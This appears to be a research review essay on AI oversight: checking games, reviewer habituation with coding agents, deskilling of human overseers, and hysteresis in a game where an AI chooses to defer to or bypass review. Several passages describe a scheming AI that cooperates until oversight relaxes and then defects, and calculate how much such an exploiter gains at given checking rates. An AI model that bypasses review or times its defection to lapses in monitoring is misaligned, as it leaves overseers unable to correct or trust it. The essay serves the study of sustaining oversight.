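In *Trust or Check?*, developers adapt to users. They earn revenue and pay fines, so users can discipline them by leaving. An AI model responds to whatever its training rewards, so lost customers or fines affect it only if the developer turns them into a training signal. The developers in the game also change gradually, which gives users time to react, whereas a single update could make every copy of an AI unsafe at once. Because users in the game can leave but cannot correct the system, the results show whether checking lasts and are only indirect evidence about whether an AI defers to correction.

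An AI might also behave well only until people stop watching. Bashir's developers cannot do this, because each one is either always safe or always unsafe. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes such a strategy. Pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and a player who checks what the other did gives up some payoff. *Trust-based cooperators* check every round until they have seen enough cooperation, then check with probability p, and lose trust for good if they catch a defection. *Trust-based defectors* cooperate until that trust threshold is reached and then defect. Perret and colleagues compare these defectors to a scheming AI, which appears aligned during training and pursues other goals once oversight relaxes.

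Even with these exploiters present, trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy in the prisoner's dilemma at intermediate checking costs. Adding both trust-based strategies raised overall cooperation in that game at every cost tested, although unconditional defection became the most common strategy when checking costs were high. Checking less also helped players recover from mistakes, because a trusting player often misses an isolated mistake and keeps cooperating, whereas a tit-for-tat player retaliates against every one. Some decline in vigilance can therefore be useful, as long as checking never stops.

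How much checking is enough depends on what the exploiter stands to gain. By the model's formula, an exploiter gets about

[1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p

rounds of defection before its partner stops cooperating, where r is the expected number of rounds and θ the trust threshold. With r = 50 and θ = 3, this is 4 rounds if p is 25 per cent and 21 if p is 4 per cent. Suppose each round of mutual cooperation is worth 1. Ignoring checking costs, defecting after the threshold pays if each unpunished defection is worth more than about 12 in the first case, but only about 2.2 in the second. In the simulations, reducing p from 25 to 4 per cent lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in games with less temptation to defect.

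This deterrent works because the exploiter loses the benefits of future cooperation. It would not deter an AI that could gain more from one unwatched action than from all that future cooperation. Perret and colleagues don't test this case, since they cap the payoff from defecting at twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. They also fix θ and p, so people in the model can't learn to check more carefully.

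### When checking depends on other people

Overseers may not resume checking even after harm occurs if much of it falls on others. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes users who move between close scrutiny and near-automatic acceptance depending on how much they trust the AI, how noticeable its errors are and how burdensome verification feels. Users who care mainly about output can settle into accepting almost everything, because fluent answers hide the errors that would have made them reconsider.

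Hila models the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone benefits if everyone verifies, but each person does better by delegating whatever the others do. Hila also writes the value of delegating, when n people do it, as

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort required and r the gain from working the same way as others. Quality falls as n grows, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output. But as long as r exceeds the rate at which quality falls divided by C, each new delegator makes delegation more attractive to the next. People who would rather verify then find themselves at a disadvantage and start delegating too. Hila calls this *delegation lock-in*, and notes that it may eventually break down if undetected errors multiply.

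The two formulations have different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegation is the only equilibrium, so a group persuaded to verify would drift back to delegating unless someone changed the payoffs, for instance by requiring audits. If the gain from matching others dominates, verification might have its own basin of attraction, and a large enough group of verifiers could lead everyone else to verify. Hila's argument is conceptual and includes no simulations or data to show which formulation fits better.

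*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies a related model in which users choose between an AI that seeks their approval and one that audits its actions for harm to the community, and hear about each other's experiences. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on how readily users respond to this shared evidence, adoption of the audited AI has a tipping point. Below it, the community tends to drift back to the approval-seeking AI, and above it, the audited AI almost certainly takes over. But once everyone has switched, the approval-seeking AI causes no new harm for people to compare against, and nothing in the model corrects an audit that measures the wrong harms.

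### How people supervise coding agents

Field data support the first half of the cycle, in which vigilance falls as people gain experience with an AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how reviewers judge pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by AI agents. Reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their experience. The typical size of a change did not fall, so simpler changes do not explain the rise. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, some of the rise could be justified if reviewers were learning which agent-written changes they could safely accept.

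Experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a more ambiguous effect on vigilance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions is.

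Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of safety checking. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Differences between new and experienced users may partly reflect who keeps using the product.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct, controlled test of vigilance, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6 per cent blocked it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer.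 But real users also approve 97 per cent of permission requests, while they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people still scrutinise decisions they consider important.

Such a decline greatly weakens deterrence. In the inspection game, an AI that bypasses review gains 1 if nobody notices. If overseers catch 17 per cent of bypasses, the AI must lose about 5 when caught for compliance to be worthwhile. If they catch 5 per cent, it must lose 19. An automated reviewer could prevent this decline, though someone would still have to check the reviewer. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, with no drop during long sessions.

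The models assume that people check less because checking is no longer worth the effort, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests other causes. Software practitioners in that study described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those more concerned about risk were not more careful when approving actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers working on safety-critical systems were less careful than others about six of the seven types of action. If people are not more vigilant when the stakes are higher, raising the stakes may not restore checking in the way the models predict.

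None of these studies follows users after a serious failure, so the second half of the cycle, in which harm leads people to resume checking, remains untested. Even if people did resume checking, they might no longer do it well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an AI erodes the skills that oversight requires.

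## Loss of overseer skill and the arrival of new overseers

Overseer skill is a slow variable. Overseers who have stopped checking can start again within a day, but if they have lost the ability to tell safe actions from harmful ones, they will take longer to regain it. They may therefore go back to examining every proposal and still catch far fewer harmful ones than they used to.

In the review game, lost skill lowers L, the value of correction. With the costs used earlier, if reviewers can catch only half the harm they once caught, L falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the safe basin shrinks from 85 to 50 per cent of the square. If they can catch less than 37.5 per cent of that harm, deference is no longer an equilibrium, even if everyone is willing to check.

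*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the problem to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research showing that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills that flying by hand requires. The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

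### A model of skill and reliance

Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi model this process in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. One person faces a long series of similar tasks and hands a fraction p of them to an AI. The person's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, and the expected error on a task done alone is (1 − θ)². The AI has a fixed skill θₐ and an expected error of (1 − θₐ)². Skill and delegation change according to

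dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the person learns from the tasks they do alone, and learns more when there is more left to learn. Skill decays on the delegated tasks at a rate set by Δ. The second equation has the same form as the replicator dynamics. Delegation grows when the AI's errors are smaller than the person's and shrinks when they are larger, at a speed set by κ.

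If p is fixed, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting level. With Δ = 2, a person who delegates a fifth of the tasks ends at a skill of 2/3, and one who delegates half ends at 1/3. Skill lost during a spell of poor practice recovers once delegation returns to its usual level.

When delegation adapts, there are two attractors, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Someone better than the AI delegates less, practises more and pulls further ahead, while someone worse delegates more, practises less and falls further behind. Between the attractors is a saddle, where the person's skill θ equals the AI's skill θₐ and delegation is p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With Δ = 2, the saddle is at p = 1/3 when θₐ = 0.5 and at p ≈ 0.05 when θₐ = 0.9.

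Huang and Vishnoi prove that the separatrix is a single curve through the saddle that never falls as skill rises, so less skilled people can afford less delegation. Numerical integration with their default settings, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, gives these limits:

| Person's skill | Highest delegation that still leads to full skill, AI skill 0.5 | The same, AI skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.9% |
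| 0.6 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 3.5% |

The drop from the middle column to the last illustrates another of their theorems, that a better AI enlarges the low-skill basin. The proof uses the fact that low skill and high delegation reinforce each other. Raising θₐ can never reduce delegation or increase the person's skill at any later time, so someone who loses all skill with a weaker AI cannot end up highly skilled with a stronger one. With these settings, the high-skill basin covers a little over a third of the square when the AI's skill is 0.5 and about 2 per cent when it is 0.9.

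### Short-run gains and slow recovery

Another theorem shows that delegation may at first improve results for people who start out less skilled than the AI, but that after some finite time they do worse than they would have without AI. For example, a person with skill 0.4 who delegates 30 per cent of tasks to an AI of skill 0.5 starts with an average error of 0.327, compared with 0.36 for someone of the same skill working alone. The person who delegates is in the low-skill basin and eventually delegates everything, with an error of 0.25, while the person working alone approaches an error of zero.

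Anyone who looked only at results would see the error fall from 0.327 to 0.25 and conclude that the arrangement was working, even though the person's own skill had disappeared. A better AI can also prolong the apparent benefit. In this example, the advantage over working alone lasts at most 0.74 units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5, and at most 10.9 units if it is 0.9.

Skill takes longer to recover than to lose. With Δ = 2, skill falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in about 1.1 units of time under full delegation. Getting back to 0.8 takes about 4.4 units, even if the person does every task alone.

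### How far the model can be trusted

Huang and Vishnoi tested whether the two basins depend on their particular equations. Both basins remain when the AI's performance varies from task to task, when the person misjudges how good the AI is, when errors follow a different power law, and when the task requires two skills that decay at different rates. Random noise in the delegation updates blurs the boundary between the basins only slightly. If people also learn from reading the AI's output, the low-skill state still exists, but people in it keep some skill. These checks are a mix of exact calculations and simulations, and none uses data from people. The model is meant to describe the general pattern of behaviour rather than predict actual rates.

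The high-skill state also depends on the assumption that a person who keeps practising eventually outperforms the AI. If human skill has a ceiling below θₐ, the AI always makes smaller errors, delegation always rises, and only the low-skill attractor remains. The model therefore predicts that overseers will lose their skill at tasks where AI already outperforms the best people, unless something other than performance limits delegation.

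Huang and Vishnoi suggest three interventions:

- People could respond more strongly to evidence that the AI did worse than they would have done. This raises the limit on delegation only for people who are already better than the AI, because the others see no such evidence on average.
- People or their employers could attach a cost to each delegated task. In units of squared error, a cost of 0.24 makes an AI of skill 0.9 as tempting as one of skill 0.5.
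- An evaluator could penalise AI-generated work when it detects it. In their version of the penalty, even certain detection makes an AI of skill 0.9 only as unattractive as one of skill 0.68.

### From doing a task to checking one

The paper models skill at doing a task and leaves review and verification to future work. If the model is applied to oversight, θ is the overseer's ability to judge an AI's proposals unaided, and p is the share of judgements that the overseer leaves to an AI reviewer or makes by trusting the AI's own account. The theorems hold under this reading only if skill at checking grows and decays in the same way as skill at doing the task.

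Real checking skill could be harder to rebuild than the model's equations imply, partly because practice without feedback teaches little. In the model, an evaluator scores every piece of work, but a real reviewer who approves a subtly harmful action may never find out.

Checking may also depend on skills that people acquire only by doing the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports experiments in which software developers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. According to Anthropic, the largest gap was on questions about debugging, which test whether a person can see that code is wrong and why. Overseers who no longer write code might therefore lose the ability to spot faults, even if they review every change.

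### Experienced doctors after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compares 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided procedures from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

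If a reviewer's value fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, L in the review game would drop from 0.8 to about 0.63, and more than three quarters of the square would still lead to deference. A robust arrangement would survive a loss of this size alone, but with less margin.

The study did not randomise doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so heavier workloads could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three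 months seems a short time to lose so much skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate was 39.5 per cent with AI. It was 31.9 per cent before AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards, but this increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The confidence intervals do not rule out a modest decline in either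 group, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of over 4,700 matched procedures at one centre. Doctors' detection without the AI did not get worse. Those who already had high detection rates improved even without the AI, while those with low rates did not change. The research team included developers of the AI system.

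These studies leave it uncertain whether AI assistance makes experienced doctors worse. In all of them, the AI marked suspicious areas while the doctor kept searching, so the doctors still practised most of the task. Overseers who let an AI make the whole judgement would practise much less.

### Learners after the AI is taken away

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, though here too the results depend on how they use the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants practised fraction problems with or without an AI that had the answers, then attempted three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these in the first experiment, compared with 74 per cent for the control group, and 71 per cent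 in the second, compared with 77 per cent. The second experiment is more reliable because it used a pretest to exclude people who could not do simple fractions. In the third, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI also did worse once they lost access to it.

These sessions lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, and participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly. The results therefore reflect missed practice and reduced effort more than the loss of an established skill. In the second experiment, people who asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

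*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues that randomised the type of help students received. Among about a thousand high-school students, access to an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores. Fan also cites a trial of 120 people in which participants with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

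AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most AI users used it as a tutor, and the few who had it write for them did worse a week later than the other AI users.

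These differences suggest that the amount of delegation may matter less than which part of the work people delegate. The model does not include this distinction, except in the version where people learn from the AI's output. None of these studies tests for two basins. Such a test would require following people long enough to see whether similar starting points lead to different outcomes, and occasionally giving them unaided tasks to measure their skill. Huang and Vishnoi propose such a procedure but apply it only to synthetic data.

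Records of overseers' everyday work are a poor substitute for tests taken without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined an online mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with other problems, students' measured retention on problems that AI could easily solve fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones, where they could use AI. An organisation that judged its overseers by their AI-assisted results could similarly miss a loss of skill.

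### A new overseer as a jump in the state

So far, skill and delegation have changed gradually. When one overseer replaces another, both can change suddenly, and the new state may lie on the other side of the separatrix. Huang and Vishnoi model a single person who never leaves, so the calculations below extend their equations to cover replacement.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and an overseer with skill 0.8 delegates 30 per cent of judgements. This is well below the limit of 62 per cent at that skill, so the overseer's skill is safe in the long run. A successor with skill 0.4 takes over and also delegates 30 per cent. The limit is now 24 per cent, so the successor drifts towards full delegation, even though the AI's share of the work did not change at the handover.

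Newcomers also bring their own standards. Someone who overlooks the AI's mistakes will overestimate its skill, and in the model perceived skill drives delegation. Unlike a difference in skill or habit, which changes the system's state, a difference in standards therefore moves the separatrix. If a newcomer believes that the AI's skill is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, the limits in the last column of the table apply. A newcomer as skilled as the previous overseer, with the same habit of delegating 30 per cent, would then be far outside the high-skill basin.

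This kind of disturbance differs from drift among equally rewarded strategies, which can also come from turnover but changes behaviour gradually. It also makes evidence on learners more important than evidence on experts, because even experienced overseers who keep their skills eventually leave, and their replacements may have learned the work with an AI that supplied the answers.

### Keeping the jump inside the basin

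Training can raise a newcomer's skill before the newcomer starts to delegate. In the example, the successor needs about 0.74 units of unaided practice to go from skill 0.4 to 0.5, at which delegating 30 per cent is just within the limit. A newcomer who intends to delegate 60 per cent must reach a skill of about 0.78, which takes roughly six times as much practice. It may therefore be easier to get the newcomer to delegate less than to train for longer.

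Permanently requiring overseers to do a minimum share of the work unaided is more reliable. If this caps delegation below its level at the saddle, which is 1/3 when the AI's skill is 0.5, overseers with any starting skill above zero eventually become better than the AI, and the low-skill attractor disappears. For an AI of skill 0.9, the cap would have to be below about 5 per cent, which gives up nearly all the labour the AI could save. A cap of 20 per cent would not make overseers better than that AI, but it would stop their skill from falling below 2/3 in the long run.

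Replacing overseers in stages can help if they work closely enough to share skills and habits. Suppose a team of ten has an average skill of 0.9 and delegates 5 per cent of judgements, while newcomers have a skill of 0.3 and delegate 60 per cent. If newcomers replace five people at once, the team's averages become 0.6 and 32.5 per cent, inside the high-skill basin. If they replace six, the averages become 0.54 and 38 per cent, just outside it. A team that needs to replace six people could do so in two groups of three, if it has time to recover in between.

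This calculation treats the team as one person with average skill and habits. If each newcomer works alone, staggering makes no difference, because a person with skill 0.3 who delegates 60 per cent is outside the basin however slowly the rest of the team changes. Staggering works only if experienced overseers stay long enough to teach their replacements, and the replacements adopt the team's habits instead of the team adopting theirs.

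Two studies conflict on who benefits from AI-assisted training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If the second pattern is more typical, newcomers should become reasonably skilled before training with AI.

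Organisations can also select for skill by testing people without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the practice records of competitive programmers. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Yao suggests that contests which prohibit AI select for people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising. The study is observational, and strong programmers may simply use AI better.

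A team that has lost its skill could hire experienced overseers and return to the high-skill basin in one jump, far faster than it could retrain. This works only while other organisations still train such people. Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI are hiring fewer junior staff, which would reduce the supply of experienced overseers some years later.

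## Distribution shift and why restoring the old conditions may not restore deference

When a new overseer takes over, the state of the system jumps but the incentives stay the same. Other disturbances change the incentives. Steady pressure towards bypass moves the equilibrium, so the parties settle short of full deference while the pressure lasts. A change in the AI's work can remove the deference equilibrium altogether. In machine learning, a change between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets later is called *distribution shift*.

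After a single push, the system returns to deference if it is still inside the basin. If a steady pressure has only moved the equilibrium, the system returns when the pressure stops. If the equilibrium disappeared for a time, the outcome depends on how far the parties drifted while it was gone. *Hysteresis* is the failure of a system to return to its old state when the old conditions are restored.

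Research on abrupt change in climates and ecosystems uses similar categories. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes shock-induced tipping, in which one finite disturbance sends a system into a competing basin. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) describes tipping that happens when slowly changing conditions cross a critical threshold, and *safe overshoot*, in which conditions cross the threshold but the system does not tip. The review game can either tip or overshoot safely, depending on how long the bad conditions last.

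### Steady pressure against an assumed correction

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something people have to maintain. Their variable τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems follow human intent, which is broader than deference. It changes according to

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

Here T is the share of human time spent steering and checking AI, Δm is the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify (counted as zero if negative), and η is how strongly that gap causes drift. Alignment settles at

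τ* = T/(T + ηΔm)

If ηΔm is 0.1, alignment settles at 0.9/1.0 = 0.9 when T = 0.9 and at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 when T = 0.1. Less oversight also slows recovery, because disturbances die out at the rate T + ηΔm, which is 1.0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. With no oversight, alignment decays exponentially, halving about every 7 units of time.

Catalini and colleagues expect η to rise sharply if firms use AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. A fivefold rise would lower the resting point at T = 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.64. But this system has no hysteresis, so if T drops to 0.1 for any length of time and then returns to 0.9, alignment climbs back to 0.9.

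Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, gets a similar result for a population of AI agents with different goals. Control pulls each agent's goal towards a target k* with strength γ, while selection gives more resources to agents whose goals pay better. The average goal k̄, weighted by resources, then follows

dk̄/dt = −γ(k̄ − k*) + Vg

where V is the spread of goals among the agents and g is how much the environment rewards a departure from the target. The average settles at a distance Vg/γ from the target. With V = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the distance is 0.1 when γ = 1 and 0.05 when γ = 2. Stronger oversight shrinks the error but never removes it, whereas changing what pays so that g is zero removes it at any γ. Qian therefore recommends spending on incentives before oversight. In tests on frontier models, however, the formula found nothing to apply to, because the models showed no spread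 in goals.

Both models assume that a force restoring alignment is always present. In the first, an hour of oversight always improves alignment, and in the second, control always pulls goals towards the target. The models can therefore estimate how far steady pressure displaces a system that corrects itself, but they provide no evidence that real systems correct themselves. In the review game, the restoring force comes from the parties' payoffs and can disappear.

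### An easy period in the review game

In this example, the review game has its usual costs, d = 0.1 for deferring and r = 0.3 for reviewing. The value of correction, L, starts at 0.8, the AI defers in 99 per cent of cases, and the human reviews in 99 per cent. Then the work becomes easy, so harmful proposals become rare and L falls to 0.2.

The human now loses 0.3 by reviewing and prevents a loss of at most 0.2, so the human does better not to review even if the AI always defers. The AI still does better by deferring as long as the human reviews more than half the cases. Reviewing therefore declines first, and deference declines later. In a numerical integration, reviewing falls below 50 per cent after about 46 units of time, when the AI is deferring more reliably than at the start. After 100 units, the human reviews 0.4 per cent of cases and the AI still defers in 98 per cent. Deference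 falls below 50 per cent only after about 138 units.

If L returns to 0.8 after 200 units, nothing happens. The AI defers in 0.2 per cent of cases and the human reviews almost none, so each party would lose by changing alone. Deference with review is a strict equilibrium again, but the system is now in the basin of bypass with rubber-stamping. Shorter easy periods have different results:

| Length of easy period | AI defers at the end | Human reviews at the end | After L returns to 0.8 |
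|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | over 99.9% | 40% | Full deference |
| 100 | 98% | 0.4% | Full deference, after the AI dips to 96% |
| 115 | 91% | 0.08% | Full deference, after the AI dips to 76% |
| 125 | 78% | 0.02% | Permanent bypass |
| 200 | 0.2% | almost 0% | Permanent bypass |

The dividing line is at about 120 units, where the AI still defers in 85 per cent of cases. Someone who tracked only its behaviour would therefore see a modest decline and might expect a full recovery.

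When L recovers, reviewing immediately benefits the human again, because the AI still defers in more than 3/8 of cases. But deferring still leaves the AI worse off until the human reviews 1/8 of cases. The outcome therefore depends on whether reviewing reaches 1/8 before deference falls below 3/8. After an easy period of 125 units, reviewing climbs only to about 0.5 per cent before deference falls below its threshold, and then both decline for good.

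The exact times depend on the starting point and on the replicator equations, under which rare behaviour changes slowly. If both parties had started at 90 per cent instead of 99, an easy period of about 55 units would have been enough to cause permanent bypass. Faster learning by the AI would also shorten the safe period.

### The cases people learn from and the cases to come

During the easy period, both parties respond correctly to the L they experience, but the harm from what they learn depends on L in later cases. Deference with review imposes a loss of 0.4 to prevent a loss of 0.2, so abandoning it gains up to 0.2 per unit of time, or at most 25 over 125 units. Once L returns to 0.8, permanent bypass loses 0.4 per unit, which cancels that gain in about 63 units.

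The order of the cases therefore matters as well as their average difficulty. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. If they arrive mixed together, the average L is 0.5 and full deference remains a strict equilibrium, as it does for any mix in which fewer than five sixths of cases are easy. If the same cases arrive as 125 units of easy work followed by 125 units of hard work, the system ends in permanent bypass. Planted test proposals could help by bringing some of the hard cases into the easy period.

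The review game optimistically assumes that both parties feel a change in L immediately, but real overseers may not. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who solve tasks alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn an answer's true quality only by verifying it. Accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal, biased towards optimism. People who have stopped checking may therefore not notice when checking becomes worthwhile again.

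Deployment can also cause the shift. Trivedi and colleagues use the term *endogenous non-stationarity* for changes in an AI's environment that come from other parties' responses to the AI. In one of their scenarios, radiologists increasingly confirm an AI's suggestions, and the AI then learns from those confirmations. Similarly, people may relax their checks because an AI handles easy work well, and then give it harder work, which would raise L just after review has lapsed.

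### What it takes to get back

Hysteresis can also arise in human ability. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems as a stock z between 0 and 1:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is how much people explore independently, and η and ρ are the rates at which capacity grows and decays. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so capacity is harder to rebuild when little of it remains, for instance because the mentors have gone. AI that replaces exploration lowers s. If s falls below a critical value, the high-capacity state disappears and z falls towards zero.

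In Battu's illustrative settings, s is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with full AI assistance, and the critical value is 0.5. These settings imply that capacity starts at about 0.95 and, without AI, recovers from any level above about 0.05. Under full assistance, capacity drops below 0.05 after a little over 5 units of time. It then continues to fall to zero even if people give up the AI entirely. People may not notice the loss in time, because performance on familiar tasks can stay high and capacity matters most when the work changes.

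The result depends on the assumption about γ. Battu notes that recovery would be smooth if γ were below 1. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation, skill also recovers from any level above zero if delegation returns to a fixed, moderate rate. There are no data yet on which assumption fits overseers.

A simulation by Biswas provides a counterexample, showing no hysteresis among 400 varied users. In the simplified equations, users copy colleagues who accept AI answers unchecked, and two stable states can exist when this influence is strong. At the strongest influence simulated, a calculation shows that hysteresis requires the advantage of being careful to stay between about 0.26 and 0.34. Biswas explains that differences between users, random events and changes in this advantage smooth out the transition in the full simulation. Visible unchecked use still raised overreliance from about 0.30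 to 0.51 on the paper's scale, but making verification visible reversed this increase. Varied teams may therefore be less prone to hysteresis than the review game implies, but copies of a single AI model vary much less.

Battu proves that where hysteresis does occur, recovery needs either a direct investment that lifts capacity above the threshold or a temporary change that lowers the threshold below current capacity. Both remedies have counterparts in the review game. An organisation could start again with a small team of diligent reviewers and an AI retrained to defer. Or it could pay 0.4 for each review, which more than covers the cost of 0.3. Reviewing would then be worthwhile even if the AI never deferred, so the bypass equilibrium would disappear. The organisation could stop paying once deference was established.

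Prevention is simpler. One option is to require the human to review at least a quarter of cases throughout the easy period. The AI still defers less and less, but when L returns to 0.8, a quarter is twice the share needed to make deferring worthwhile. The AI's log-odds of deferring fall by at most 0.05 per unit of time during the easy period and rise by at least 0.1 afterwards, so recovery takes at most half as long as the decline, however long the easy period was. Alternatively, a developer could stop retraining the AI while work is easy. Its deference would then stay at 99 per cent, and reviewers would have a reason to return as soon as L recovered. The developer would have to wait until they were reviewing at least an eighth of cases before resuming training.

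### Exploration can create and destroy equilibria

Equilibria can also disappear when no payoff changes. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, add exploration to the replicator equations. With two options, a player's log-odds of choosing one of them change in proportion to

payoff advantage − δ × current log-odds

where δ is the exploration rate. The second term pushes behaviour back towards an even mix. At a low δ, a game with two strict equilibria has a stable state near each. As δ rises, one of these states can meet the unstable state between them, and both vanish.

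They demonstrate this in a stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 each if both choose the stag and 1.5 each if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. The hunters start near joint stag hunting, explore more, and then reduce exploration to zero. They end up hunting hares and keep doing so, although the payoffs are the same as at the start. Enough exploration by just one of them has the same effect. If both explore equally, one can calculate that the stag state vanishes when δ reaches about 0.36. Just before that, each hunter still chooses the stag about 82 per cent of the time, so their behaviour gives little sign of how close the change is.

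In the terms of the review game, this stag hunt has L = 2.5 and d = r = 1.5. When d and r are that high relative to L, a temporary burst of exploration can end deference permanently. With L = 0.8, d = 0.1 and r = 0.3, exploration has the opposite effect. A δ slightly above 0.05 for both parties is enough to remove the bypass state, and they settle at deference after the burst. A developer could use this to escape bypass, although a period of more random behaviour is dangerous if a single unreviewed action can do great harm.

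The theorem behind this rescue applies only if L is more than twice each cost, which here means above 0.6. Below that, the review game resembles another of Leonardos and Piliouras's examples, the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player prefers a different shared outcome. In that game, the final state depends on when and how much each player explores, and the switch is sometimes reversible. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that the gain or loss from a period of exploration can be arbitrarily large. Changing the exploration rate during training therefore counts as a change in conditions, even if the rewards and reviewers stay the same.

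### Slow recovery can look like no recovery

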